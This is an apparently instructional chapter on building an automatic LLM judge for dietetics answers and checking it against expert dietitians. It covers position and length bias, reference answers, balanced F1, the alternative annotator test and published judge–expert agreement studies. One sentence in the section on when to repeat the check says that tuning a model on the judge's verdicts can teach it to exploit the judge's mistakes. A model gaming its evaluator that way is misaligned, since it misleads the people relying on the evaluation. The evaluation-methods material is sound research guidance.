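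## Setting up an automatic judge and checking it against experts

Three dietitians can't judge enough answers for the largest studies the company might want. Detecting a true win rate of 52% takes thousands of questions, and every new version of F would need new verdicts. An automatic judge makes studies of that size affordable. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, puts the cost of having Gemini 3.8 Flash check an answer against one criterion at $0.00084, or $8.40 for 10,000 checks. Before relying on such a judge, the company needs to measure how closely its verdicts match the dietitians'.

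### From prompt to verdict

Most judges are ordinary chatbots with a special prompt. For a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains the question, the two answers labelled A and B, the qualities to consider and the format of the verdict. *TrustJudge* (2025) prints a typical example, which instructs the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its comparison briefly, and end with a letter in square brackets for A, B or a tie. Creativity is irrelevant when comparing two potassium limits, so the company should give the judge the same instructions as the dietitians. Otherwise, they may disagree only because they used different criteria.

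A judge can also give one answer a score, or check it against a rubric. Hisada and colleagues used HealthBench's grading prompt, which gives the judge a conversation, an answer and a single criterion. The judge returns a short explanation followed by true or false. The prompt includes rules that a person might find obvious. When a criterion describes a fault, such as "is overly verbose", the judge should mark it true only if the answer has that fault. When a criterion gives examples after "such as", an answer can meet it without including them all. A HealthBench case in this study has about 13 criteria, so each answer needs about 13 calls to the judge.

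An automatic judge's reliability depends on both the scoring format and the size of the model. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* used sentences from drilling reports to compare a single score, a weighted score on several criteria, and separate criteria scores combined outside the model. Larger judges were more consistent, but changing the prompt or the method of combining scores still caused large shifts in reliability. Smaller judges failed to keep track of numbers and technical terms even when given criteria, which would be a serious weakness in dietetics.

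Software then extracts the verdict from the judge's reply, but some replies contain no readable verdict. Hisada and colleagues retried up to ten times and then recorded the mark as missing. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, counted unreadable replies as "not met". That rule lowers a model's score if its answers often cause unreadable replies, for example by being very long, so the company should report how many replies were unreadable.

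A judge may also be inconsistent. When Hisada and colleagues had the same answers marked twice against the same criteria, 7.3% of the marks changed. Such changes largely average out over hundreds of questions, but they make a single mark unreliable.

### Position, length and self-preference

An automatic judge's verdict can depend on which answer it sees first. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, GPT-4 compared two similar answers from one model and gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Newer judges may be more consistent, and the company can easily check by running every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* for security chatbots built at IBM. In each order, a model earned 3 points for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so if the judge chose whichever answer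 came first, both models earned 3 points and neither gained an advantage. The company could count such reversals as ties and publish how many there were. The *TrustJudge* prompt tells the judge to ignore the order, but the company would still have to swap the answers to check whether it does.

Automatic judges can reward length more than people do, and long answers keep an advantage even when the judge uses a rubric. In the study by Hisada and colleagues, answers from the Japanese model LLM-jp 4.1 8B had a median length of 1,060 characters, compared with 4,434 for an earlier version that reasons before answering. The share of completeness criteria met was 24.6 percentage points lower for the newer model. Hisada and colleagues think brevity is the likely reason, and some of the missing detail may have been useful to patients.

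To check whether the judge favors longer answers for their useful detail or for length alone, the company can compare its choices with the dietitians' on questions where F gave the longer answer. If the dietitians preferred F on 57% of these questions and the judge chose it on 70%, the judge overrates F. If the two agree on questions where F's answer is shorter, length probably explains the difference.

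**Self-preference.** A judge may favour answers from its own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three model families wrote the answers, and two of them also supplied judges. The researchers measured how far each judge's ratings of its own family departed from people's ratings, then subtracted the same figure for the other judges. The difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations, no more than chance would produce. A preference shared by all the judges would have cancelled out, and other model families may behave differently.

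The simplest precaution is to choose a judge whose developer made neither B nor the model that the company tuned to make F. Another option is to add a second judge. Hisada and colleagues' main judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the models they tested, so they had Gemini 3.8 Flash re-mark answers from nine of the models. The two judges gave the same mark 86.0% of the time, and the study's conclusions did not change.

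### Giving the judge the facts

A judge model that has learned a wrong fact, such as an incorrect potassium limit, will prefer the answer that repeats it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) studied this problem using answers that people had labelled correct or incorrect, including answers to finance questions such as how the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership differ. Judges graded much less reliably on questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people was high. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person helped a great deal. A weaker judge with a good reference answer could do better than a stronger judge with a reference answer written by a model.

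This matters for F and B because the questions that separate two strong models tend to be hard, and the judge may get them wrong too.

Source documents can serve the same purpose. In the IBM study, 30 security experts wrote 115 open-ended questions, and the judge, OpenAI's o3, received documents that experts had selected for each one. The judge agreed with experts' preferences 80% of the time without the documents and over 90% of the time with them. Levi and colleagues don't report how many comparisons these figures cover or how often two experts agreed, so it is unclear how close the judge came to replacing an expert. The documents also contained everything needed to answer each question, and a judge that has to search a library of guidelines may miss the relevant page.

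A reference answer is best for questions with one right answer. For a week of menus, it could lead the judge to penalise a sound plan because its foods differ from those in the reference. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, avoids this by having the judge check answers against financial evidence from the relevant date instead of a reference answer. In *FrontierFinance*, the judge could search US company filings and read spreadsheets. The dietetics judge could use the same editions of the guidelines and food tables as the dietitians.

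Experts can also put the facts into a rubric, but then any mistake in the rubric carries over to the verdict. One HealthBench case is about chest pain in Brazil. An unadapted Japanese translation of its rubric still required answers to give Brazilian emergency numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and scored 0.51 out of 1. After doctors adapted the rubric to Japan, the same answer scored 0.84. None of the 54 answers from 18 models met the translated criterion on calling an ambulance, but 48 met the corrected one.

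Hisada and colleagues also found faults in the original English rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice, and another rubric both rewarded and penalised advice about skipping doses of an antidepressant. More than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original text rather than the translation. A dietitian should therefore read every criterion before the judge uses it.

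### Comparing the judge with the dietitians

The company already has three verdicts on each of its 200 questions. It could use 60 questions to improve the judge's prompt and keep the other 140 for the test, because a prompt adjusted until it works on 60 questions will look better on those than on new ones.

The dietitians must give their verdicts without seeing the judge's. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people asked to correct a judge's output tend to accept it without scrutiny. Raters in Hwang and colleagues' study seldom kept their own view after seeing the judge's. *FinTradeBench* uses a safer method, finalizing the judge first and then comparing it with blinded human ratings.

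The next step is to compare judge–expert agreement with expert–expert agreement on the same questions. Suppose that, leaving out ties, the dietitians were unanimous on 84 of the 140 questions and split two to one on the other 56. The judge sided with the majority on 76 of the unanimous questions and 36 of the split ones. The company could then report any of these figures:

| Comparison | Agreement |
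|---|---|
| One dietitian with another | 73% |
| Judge with one dietitian | 76% |
| Judge with the majority | 80% |
| One dietitian with the majority, including that dietitian's own vote | 87% |

The fair comparison is between the judge's 76% and the dietitians' 73%, because both figures measure agreement with a single dietitian. The judge's 80% measures agreement with the majority verdict, which is steadier than one person's, so comparing it with 73% favors the judge. Comparing it with the dietitians' 87% favors the dietitians, because their own verdicts helped form the majority.

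An overall figure can hide a judge's weakness on one criterion. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two lawyers graded answers to 87 bar exam questions separately for facts, cited articles and legal analysis, so a judge can be tested on each. The company should check its judge separately on accuracy, completeness and harm. It can also give the judge the answers in which it planted errors for the dietitians, because a judge that usually picks the same winner as the dietitians may still miss a dangerous sodium target.

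The direction of the judge's errors matters as much as their number. In the example, the judge disagreed with the majority on 28 of 140 questions, so agreement was 80%. If it wrongly chose F on 14 of those 28 and B on the other 14, F's win rate would be unchanged. If it wrongly chose F on 24 and B on 4, F's win rate would rise by 20/140, or about 14 percentage points.

### Balanced F1 in medical rubrics

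Studies that follow HealthBench usually measure a judge's accuracy on rubrics with balanced F1, also called macro-F1. Like kappa, it is harder to inflate than percent agreement when most of the marks are the same. Suppose a dietitian marks 80 of 100 criteria as met. A judge that marks all 100 as met agrees with the dietitian 80% of the time but misses all 20 unmet criteria.

F1 for the "met" marks is

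F1 = 2 × *both* / (2 × *both* + *judge only* + *dietitian only*)

where *both* is the number of criteria that both marked as met, and the other two terms count those that only one of them did. The calculation for "not met" works the same way, and balanced F1 is the average of the two. For the judge that marks everything as met, the two values are 0.89 and 0, so balanced F1 is 0.44. Another judge might agree on 70 of the 80 met criteria and 10 of the 20 unmet ones. Its agreement is also 80%, but its balanced F1 is 0.69.

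In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians marked each answer independently, and balanced F1 between them was 0.756. The research team then settled their disagreements, producing 997 final marks. Nine judge set-ups scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against those marks. Hisada and colleagues point out that all nine exceeded the agreement between physicians, but that figure compares the physicians with each other, not with the final marks. Against the final marks, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any judge. Their scores are somewhat inflated because their own marks were used to produce the final ones.

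A smaller but more informative check in the same paper used the cases that overlapped with OpenAI's published set of physicians' marks in English. The judges scored about 0.67 against the physicians, while the physicians scored 0.728 with each other, so by this comparison the judges had not matched a physician.

All nine judges were also too strict. On a scale where 1 is full marks, their marks were 0.046 to 0.219 lower than the physicians' settled marks. Making a judge reason for longer did not help, since Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.851 with reasoning off and 0.825 at the medium setting. The researchers set the rules for choosing a judge before comparing the candidates, including that the main judge must repeat at least 90% of its own marks. The company should do the same, so that it can't choose whichever judge gives F the highest marks.

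*ClinConsensus* offers a fairer comparison. Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, separately marked the same answers from 11 models, and each group gave 82,500 marks. The table shows the balanced F1 between each judge and each group.

| Judge | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' marks | 0.844 | 0.808 |

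The two groups' average agreement score was 0.772, so GPT-5.1 came close to the human level of agreement and the trained judge exceeded it. The trained judge's training data did not include answers from these 11 models, but it may have included the same cases and criteria, which would make the judge's task easier than marking new questions.

GPT-5.1 was again strict, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A pass mark based on its scores would therefore reject answers that the physicians would accept. Its strictness affected the ranking of models less, as GPT-5.1 and the trained judge shared four of their top five models.

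### The alternative annotator test

A company that finds that its dietitians agree with the judge 76% of the time and with each other 73% of the time still has to decide whether that is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test that gives a yes or no answer in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three human raters and usually between 50 and 100 items.

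1. Leave out one dietitian. On each question, see whether the judge or that dietitian agrees better with the other two.
2. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as the dietitian, and how often the dietitian did at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the dietitian's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the judge, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
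4. Repeat for each dietitian, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them, which means two out of three.

Suppose that the judge agreed better with the other two dietitians on 12 of 100 questions, the dietitian left out agreed better on 18, and they tied on 70. The judge then did at least as well as the dietitian on 82% of questions, and the dietitian did at least as well as the judge on 88%. The difference of 0.06 is well below the allowance of 0.2, and the standard error is about 0.055, so the judge wins this round (*t* = −2.6). With an allowance of 0.1 it would not (*t* = −0.7). A judge that passes may therefore be slightly worse than a dietitian but cheap enough to be worth using, so a report of the test has to state the allowance.

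On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, whose comparisons had helped make automatic judges popular. That dataset had only 120 items and about two raters per item, so the failure is weak evidence against the models. Results also differed by criterion. When models examined photographs of skin lesions, all of them passed for colour-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Adding four examples with human verdicts to the prompt improved nearly all the judges, but asking them to reason step by step made many worse.

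The original test requires the same people to rate every item. This suits the company's three dietitians but not a larger panel in which each person rates a few questions. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with several human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the judge's, and recalculates the agreement. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If Krippendorff's alpha among the dietitians were 0.44, disagreement would be 0.56, so the judge could lower alpha by about 0.056 and still pass.

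Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt and in 95 with whichever of five prompts worked best. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results makes passing easier, which is another reason for the company to choose its prompt using separate questions.

### When the experts are a weak standard

Both tests use the human raters' choices as the correct answers. If the raters are often wrong, a judge can match them and be wrong just as often. Suppose two dietitians each choose the better answer 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A judge that is also right 75% of the time, with mistakes independent of theirs, agrees with each dietitian 62.5% of the time, so it matches the human ceiling even though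 a quarter of its verdicts are wrong.

| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with a dietitian who is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 55.0% |
| 75% | 62.5% |
| 95% | 72.5% |

Unreliable raters also make good and bad judges harder to tell apart. In the table, a 35-point gap in accuracy shrinks to a 17.5-point gap in agreement. If the dietitians were guessing, every judge would agree with them half the time. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using their test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2. The doctors in the NYU study, with an alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, would at best just meet this threshold.

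An automatic judge often makes some of the same mistakes as the dietitians, so its agreement with them can overstate its accuracy. To measure accuracy, the company needs some questions for which it knows the right verdict, such as answer pairs with planted errors or disagreements that a guideline has settled.

### Why judges agreeing with each other isn't enough

Agreement among several judges is much cheaper to collect than experts' verdicts, but it does not prove that the judges are right. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 42 judges, although their main comparison with people used only five, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Three people and the five judges rated 1,182 answers about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

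| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality, which has checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On linguistic acceptability, the automatic judges agreed with each other as much as the human raters did, but they agreed much less with the human raters. The judges' ratings apparently reflected a shared standard of good language that differed from the human raters' standard. Measuring only the agreement among judges would not have revealed this difference.

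A panel of judges averages out individual biases but keeps the ones the judges share. Mukherjee and colleagues compared panels of different sizes with the average rating from two people, and used a third person's agreement with that average as the human standard. On linguistic acceptability, their results convert from angles to approximate correlations of 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for five judges and 0.43 for the third person. They estimated that an unlimited number of such judges would reach only 0.40. On hallucinations, a very large panel would nearly match the third person, and on task quality, two judges were enough to do slightly better. The study used everyday questions and some older models as judges, so the exact figures may not apply to a dietetics panel.

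Disagreement within a panel is still useful. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which discusses chatbots in finance, recommends sending cases with high disagreement to an expert instead of averaging the scores. The company should also send the dietitians a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree, because a mistake shared by all the judges would otherwise go unnoticed.

### When to repeat the check

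A validation applies only to the judge, prompt and systems that were tested. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* recommends keeping the judge's version fixed, documenting its prompt, and having specialists periodically check its output against examples that people have rated. The company could keep the 140 test questions and run them again whenever the judge's developer releases an update. If F's win rate on the original answers changes by more than it does between repeated runs, the judge has changed rather than F.

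A new version of F also needs new verdicts from dietitians, because the old ones cover only the old answers. In *ClinConsensus*, agreement between the two groups of physicians ranged from 0.706 on answers from Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 on answers from DeepSeek V3.2. Zheng and colleagues found that low agreement often came from plausible answers that omitted something important, such as when to seek emergency care. If F improves and its mistakes shift from obvious errors to subtle omissions, a judge that worked well on the old version may fail on the new one. The risk is greater if the company uses the judge's verdicts to tune F, because training can teach F to exploit the judge's mistakes.

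## Where automatic judges and experts disagree

Once the company has tested its judge, it can compare the result with published ones, which vary widely. In one study, a judge agreed with physicians about as often as expected by chance, while in others, judges agreed with experts on more than 90% of verdicts. The differences between these studies suggest which parts of the dietitians' work a judge could do well.

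### GPT-4 against dietitians and psychologists

In an early study, Szymanski and colleagues compared GPT-4 as an automatic judge with experts in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 questions for each field, with the dietetics questions covering subjects such as managing a disease or avoiding an allergen. GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo answered each question. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the answers in both. In a follow-up, ten lay raters per field, recruited through Prolific, also chose between the answers.

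| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and the experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 in the role of an expert, and the experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and the lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 in the role of an expert, and the lay raters | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay raters more often than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences. The results fit this explanation, but the study didn't test it.

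The differences in the table are uncertain because they seem to rest on only 25 questions per field. Every figure for GPT-4 is a multiple of 4%, so the researchers seem to have compared it with one combined human verdict per question. If so, giving GPT-4 the expert role improved its result by one question in each field. The gap between lay raters and experts was four questions in dietetics and five in mental health. The paper reports this gap as statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001), but with so few questions it could be chance. A combined verdict also varies less than one person's, which would favor GPT-4 in the comparison with the experts' 75% and 72%.

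The experts' written reasons show that they looked for errors and for advice that could hurt someone. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian rejected a misleading statement about carbohydrates. GPT-4 often overlooked such faults and repeated details from the answer it had chosen.

GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred short, simple answers that a client could take in. One psychologist liked a brief answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 and the experts agreed more about tone and about referring people to a professional. However, the researchers asked GPT-4 for its reasons only after it had chosen, so its explanations may not describe why it chose as it did.

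Judges have become much stronger since then, but stronger models don't always agree more closely with experts. In the studies below, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to physicians' verdicts on patients' questions, while the far more capable Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol marked student projects more than 40 points lower than teaching assistants did. Several newer judges also tend to be stricter than experts and find faults that experts let pass, whereas GPT-4 was usually too lenient.

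### Preferences between long documents

Rating for OpenAI's GDPval is much more demanding than choosing between two short answers. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Evaluating one model required nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or about 2,000 hours of expert time.

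To save that time, OpenAI trained a model to make the comparisons as the professionals would. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. This five-point gap is larger than it looks because random choice could reach about 56% on GDPval's measure of agreement. After allowing for chance, agreement is about 0.23 for the judge and 0.34 for two professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the judge a full substitute for experts and don't offer automatic results for every task.

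Appearance may explain some of the remaining gap. The professionals cared about layout and style as well as accuracy, and GPT-5 lost to human work mainly because of formatting errors. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to turn its files into images and check them, its win rate with human graders rose by five percentage points.

Models have improved greatly on these tasks. When GDPval appeared in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. A year later, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the public GDPval tasks. An automatic judge gave its work 88.1% of the available credit on expert-written rubrics. Unlike a win rate, that score doesn't show how often professionals would prefer Carbon's work to a colleague's.

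Carbon scored almost the same, 88.2%, without the tool that let it view images, including images of its own pages. Singh and colleagues conclude that GDPval tasks rarely depend on vision. Another possibility is that the rubrics give little credit for appearance, which human graders rewarded. If so, a judge could apply the rubric perfectly and still disagree with professionals about which document is better.

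Agreement was much worse for hospital discharge notes. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) had five model set-ups each write German notes for 30 cases at a Swiss hospital. Nine physicians scored all 150 notes from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including accuracy, organisation and brevity. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model that had written none of the notes, scored them on the same form.

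The researchers then checked how often two raters favoured the same set-up. Pairs of physicians agreed 62% to 74% of the time, while the judge agreed with individual physicians 46% to 58% of the time. Random choice would give 50%. Agreement among the physicians was itself weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.326. But their disagreements can't fully explain the judge's poor result, because it agreed with every physician less often than any two physicians agreed with each other.

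### Agreement about rankings

An automatic judge can be unreliable on single answers and still rank models much as experts do. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models incomplete evidence, such as a company's quarterly filing or an accident record, and asked for explanations worth investigating. Experts and an automatic judge, Seed-2.0-Pro, each compared 1,500 pairs of answers. Kendall's tau between their overall rankings of the models was 0.90. If neither ranking has ties, they ordered 95% of model pairs the same way.

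Tau was 0.97 in finance but only 0.53 in biomedicine, which means the automatic and expert rankings put about 98% and 76% of model pairs in the same order. Zhong and colleagues attribute the low figure to "interdisciplinary noise". The small number of comparisons may also be part of the reason. If the 1,500 comparisons were spread evenly across the benchmark's six fields, each pair of models had only two or three per field, so a few unusual verdicts could change their order. The same group of models led both rankings.

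Automatic judges also agree with each other more about averages than about individual answers. Patel and colleagues had three small models from different companies mark the same answers to 615 business-school questions. All three judges ranked the three tested models in the same order overall, but they produced identical rankings on only 35% of individual questions.

A judge's ranking of models can depend on whether it scores answers or compares them in pairs. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the judge did both, scoring answers from 1 to 5. In the scientific fields, at least 95% of the scores were 4 or higher, so they did little to separate the models. Tau between the rankings from scores and those from pairwise comparisons ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 across the fields. The judge's disagreement with experts in biomedicine was therefore about as large as the disagreement a change of format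 can cause.

A ranking is less useful for the company than for a leaderboard, because the company is comparing only two models. A judge that orders 95% of pairs correctly may still get that pair wrong, since its errors are likely to be between models of similar quality.

### Two close matches

Experts and automatic judges agreed most on tasks where both followed the same detailed rules. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' verdicts on 1,285 chatbot exchanges with those of a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The exchanges were between 112 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and AIVA, a chatbot that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from an operation.

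Two physicians separately decided whether each message was within AIVA's job and whether AIVA had dealt with it correctly. They settled disagreements by discussion, sometimes with a third physician. The automatic judge's prompt turned these decisions into a fixed sequence of steps, with worked examples and rules for borderline cases, such as messages about wound drains or insurance. The judge also received excerpts from the clinic's approved guidance. The researchers refined the prompt on 132 invented questions and left it unchanged for the real ones.

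The judge put 93.1% of the exchanges in the same category as the physicians did, with a kappa of 0.85. Considering only whether AIVA had responded correctly gives this table:

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

The judge's errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so its figure for AIVA's overall accuracy (71.1%) was close to the physicians' (72.2%). But of the 357 responses the physicians rejected, the judge passed 35, about one in ten. That rate may be acceptable for tracking AIVA's average quality, but it is high for a safety check. AIVA and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

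Singh and colleagues reported even closer agreement on their own benchmark, in which AI agents produce professional documents from drawings, scans, charts and other files. Each task averages about 71 criteria. A criterion gives the expected value, the permitted margin or the required feature, so nobody has to solve the task again to mark it. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, could view the finished pages and run code to inspect spreadsheet formulas.

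Three experts marked one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. Two experts gave the same verdict on 99.8% of criteria, and the automatic judge agreed with an expert on 96.2%, with a kappa of 0.91. The study covered only the more important criteria and left out some criteria that nearly all work passed, so agreement on minor formatting points could differ.

The automatic judge and an expert disagreed on 3.8% of verdicts, 19 times the 0.2% on which two experts disagreed. Because the experts almost always agreed with each other, almost all of the judge's disagreements with them must be its mistakes. The judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed, sometimes because the right value appeared somewhere in the document even though the final answer was different. It failed 2.1% of the criteria that most experts had passed, often because it required exact wording.

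### What separates close matches from poor ones

The table compares the main results. The chance column gives the agreement expected from raters who ignore the answers. In the first four rows, this figure is calculated as if the possible verdicts were equally common.

| Study | Two experts | Judge and experts | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietetics | 75% | 64% | 50% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, mental health | 72% | 60% | 50% |
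| Patwardhan and colleagues, professional work | 71% | 66% | 56% |
| Burn and colleagues, discharge notes | 62–74% | 46–58% | 50% |
| Collaco and colleagues, patients' questions | Settled by discussion | 93% | 53% |
| Singh and colleagues, factual criteria | 99.8% | 96.2% | 58% |

#### Explicit criteria

In the two cases where the judge and experts agreed closely, the instructions defined what counts as a pass. Naming a quality without defining a pass does much less to produce agreement. The physicians and the judge in the discharge-note study used the same nine named qualities and still disagreed. When Szymanski and colleagues asked which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 agreed with dietitians 56% of the time, less often than on overall preference. It agreed with psychologists 80% of the time, but each percentage is based on only about ten questions.

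Two automatic judges can also give different scores with the same rubric. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mark four models' answers to 40 invented cases about blood-vessel treatment. Both judges used the same six criteria, each worth up to 2 points. The intraclass correlation between their scores was only 0.153, partly because both gave two of the models very high scores, so those scores varied little.

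Claude and GPT-4o disagreed most about Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received 431 of 480 points from Claude and 273 from GPT-4o. Gemini had received all 40 cases in one session and sometimes answered about the wrong patient. Claude tended to give these answers partial credit for sound medical reasoning, while GPT-4o gave them almost none. The study had no human raters, so it can't show which judge was closer to an expert. But a surgeon can't use advice about the wrong patient, and one line in the rubric could have settled how to score it. Dinc and Ardic identified the two approaches only after seeing the scores, so their explanation needs a new test.

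An experiment with planted errors also shows the effect of an explicit rule. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) made seven copies of a good project (code and a short paper) and planted one fault in each. Seven models graded every copy three times. The table gives average marks, in per cent, for the original and four of the copies.

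| Planted fault | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Haiku 4.5 | All seven graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 92 | 100 | 95 |
| Invented data, described as downloaded | 0 | 0 | 100 | 14 |
| Analysis leaves out an adjustment that the paper claims | 77 | 77 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong headline result | 82 | 87 | 100 | 92 |
| Wrong source named for the data | 83 | 90 | 100 | 93 |

The rubric required a mark of zero overall for using invented data, and six of the seven graders applied that rule. It had no such rule for a wrong headline result, which lowered the average mark by only three points. The graders may still have noticed the error, since the rubric had 26 items and a false result could lose only a few points. Alexander did not have people mark these copies, and human graders might have deducted no more. For the company, this is another reason to make the most important safety items compulsory.

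#### Facts the judge can check

A criterion such as "limits sodium to 2 g a day" specifies both what to check and the correct figure. The judge in Singh and colleagues' study had the expected values, and the one in Collaco and colleagues' study had the clinic's guidance. Both judges also had explicit criteria, so the results can't separate the effect of the criteria from that of the reference information. In the IBM security study, documents alone raised the judge's agreement with experts, so access to the facts seems to help by itself.

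A guideline can't help much when automatic judges and experts disagree about priorities. It gives the potassium limit, but it doesn't cover whether a frightened client needs a longer or shorter answer.

#### The gap in quality between answers

An automatic judge and an expert, like two human raters, agree more easily when one answer is clearly better. In the discharge-note study, physicians rated the different set-ups similarly, with median scores between 28 and 33 on a scale from 9 to 45. At the Mayo Clinic, physicians rejected more than a quarter of AIVA's responses. Some of these failed because the chatbot had found no relevant guidance, which is easier to recognise than a subtle medical error.

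The rankings by Zhong and colleagues fit this pattern. The judge's ratings of the models spanned about 490 points in finance and 345 in biomedicine, on a scale similar to Elo. Models with closer ratings are easier to rank in the wrong order. However, the ratings come from the judge, and the biomedical range may be narrower because the judge was less able to interpret biomedical answers and tell them apart.

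A large gap in quality between two models doesn't guarantee high agreement, though. GPT-4o was a much stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo, yet GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on only 64% of their answers. When the dietitians can write down what makes an answer correct, the company can reasonably hope for agreement above 90%. For "Which answer is better for this client?", it should expect agreement closer to the 60% range, especially if F and B are of similar quality.

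### Who is right when they differ

All these studies treat the experts' verdict as the standard. When a question has a right answer and the two sides choose opposite winners, one of them is wrong, and it need not be the judge. Suppose a dietitian is right with probability *h*, the judge is right with probability *j*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the judge is right is

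*j*(1 − *h*) / [*j*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *j*)]

For a dietitian who is right 90% of the time, this gives:

| Judge's accuracy | Chance that the judge is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 68% |

When the automatic judge is weak and disagrees with the dietitian, the company can usually assume that the dietitian is right. That assumption fails as judges improve, so each disagreement becomes a reason to check both verdicts.

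#### Asking graders to review the judge

Patel and colleagues asked three annotators with experience of grading in business schools to assess an automatic judge's scores directly. The annotators first scored the answers without seeing the automatic scores, and the correlation between the two sets was only moderate, at 0.54. After seeing the automatic scores, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of the assignments, they thought the automatic score was as good as their own or better.

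This suggests that many of the differences were within the range a reasonable grader would allow. But the figures come from only ten answers that all three annotators marked, or at most 30 reviews. People also tend to defer to a judge's verdict once they see it, as Hwang and colleagues' raters did. A stronger test would show reviewers two marks without saying which came from a person.

Collaco and colleagues found similar disagreements in the Mayo Clinic study when they looked at the 50 responses that physicians had accepted and the judge had rejected. In half of them, the judge's objection was that AIVA had given relevant information but hadn't answered the exact question, for example about timing or technique. In another ten, it was that AIVA had sent the patient to emergency services without dealing with the concern itself. The first objection is reasonable if a patient asks when they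 can drive again and gets general advice about recovery, but the physicians may have thought the answer safe and good enough. The researchers did not do the same review for the responses that the judge had accepted and the physicians had rejected, where a mistake by the judge would matter more.

#### Strict judges and lenient teachers

Alexander also had the seven models mark 56 real projects by third-year statistics students, then compared their marks with teaching assistants' marks on 22 rubric items worth 100 points. Four of the models are shown here.

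| Grader | Average difference from the teaching assistants | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | −41.2 points | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 points | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 points | 0.69 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 points | 0.46 |

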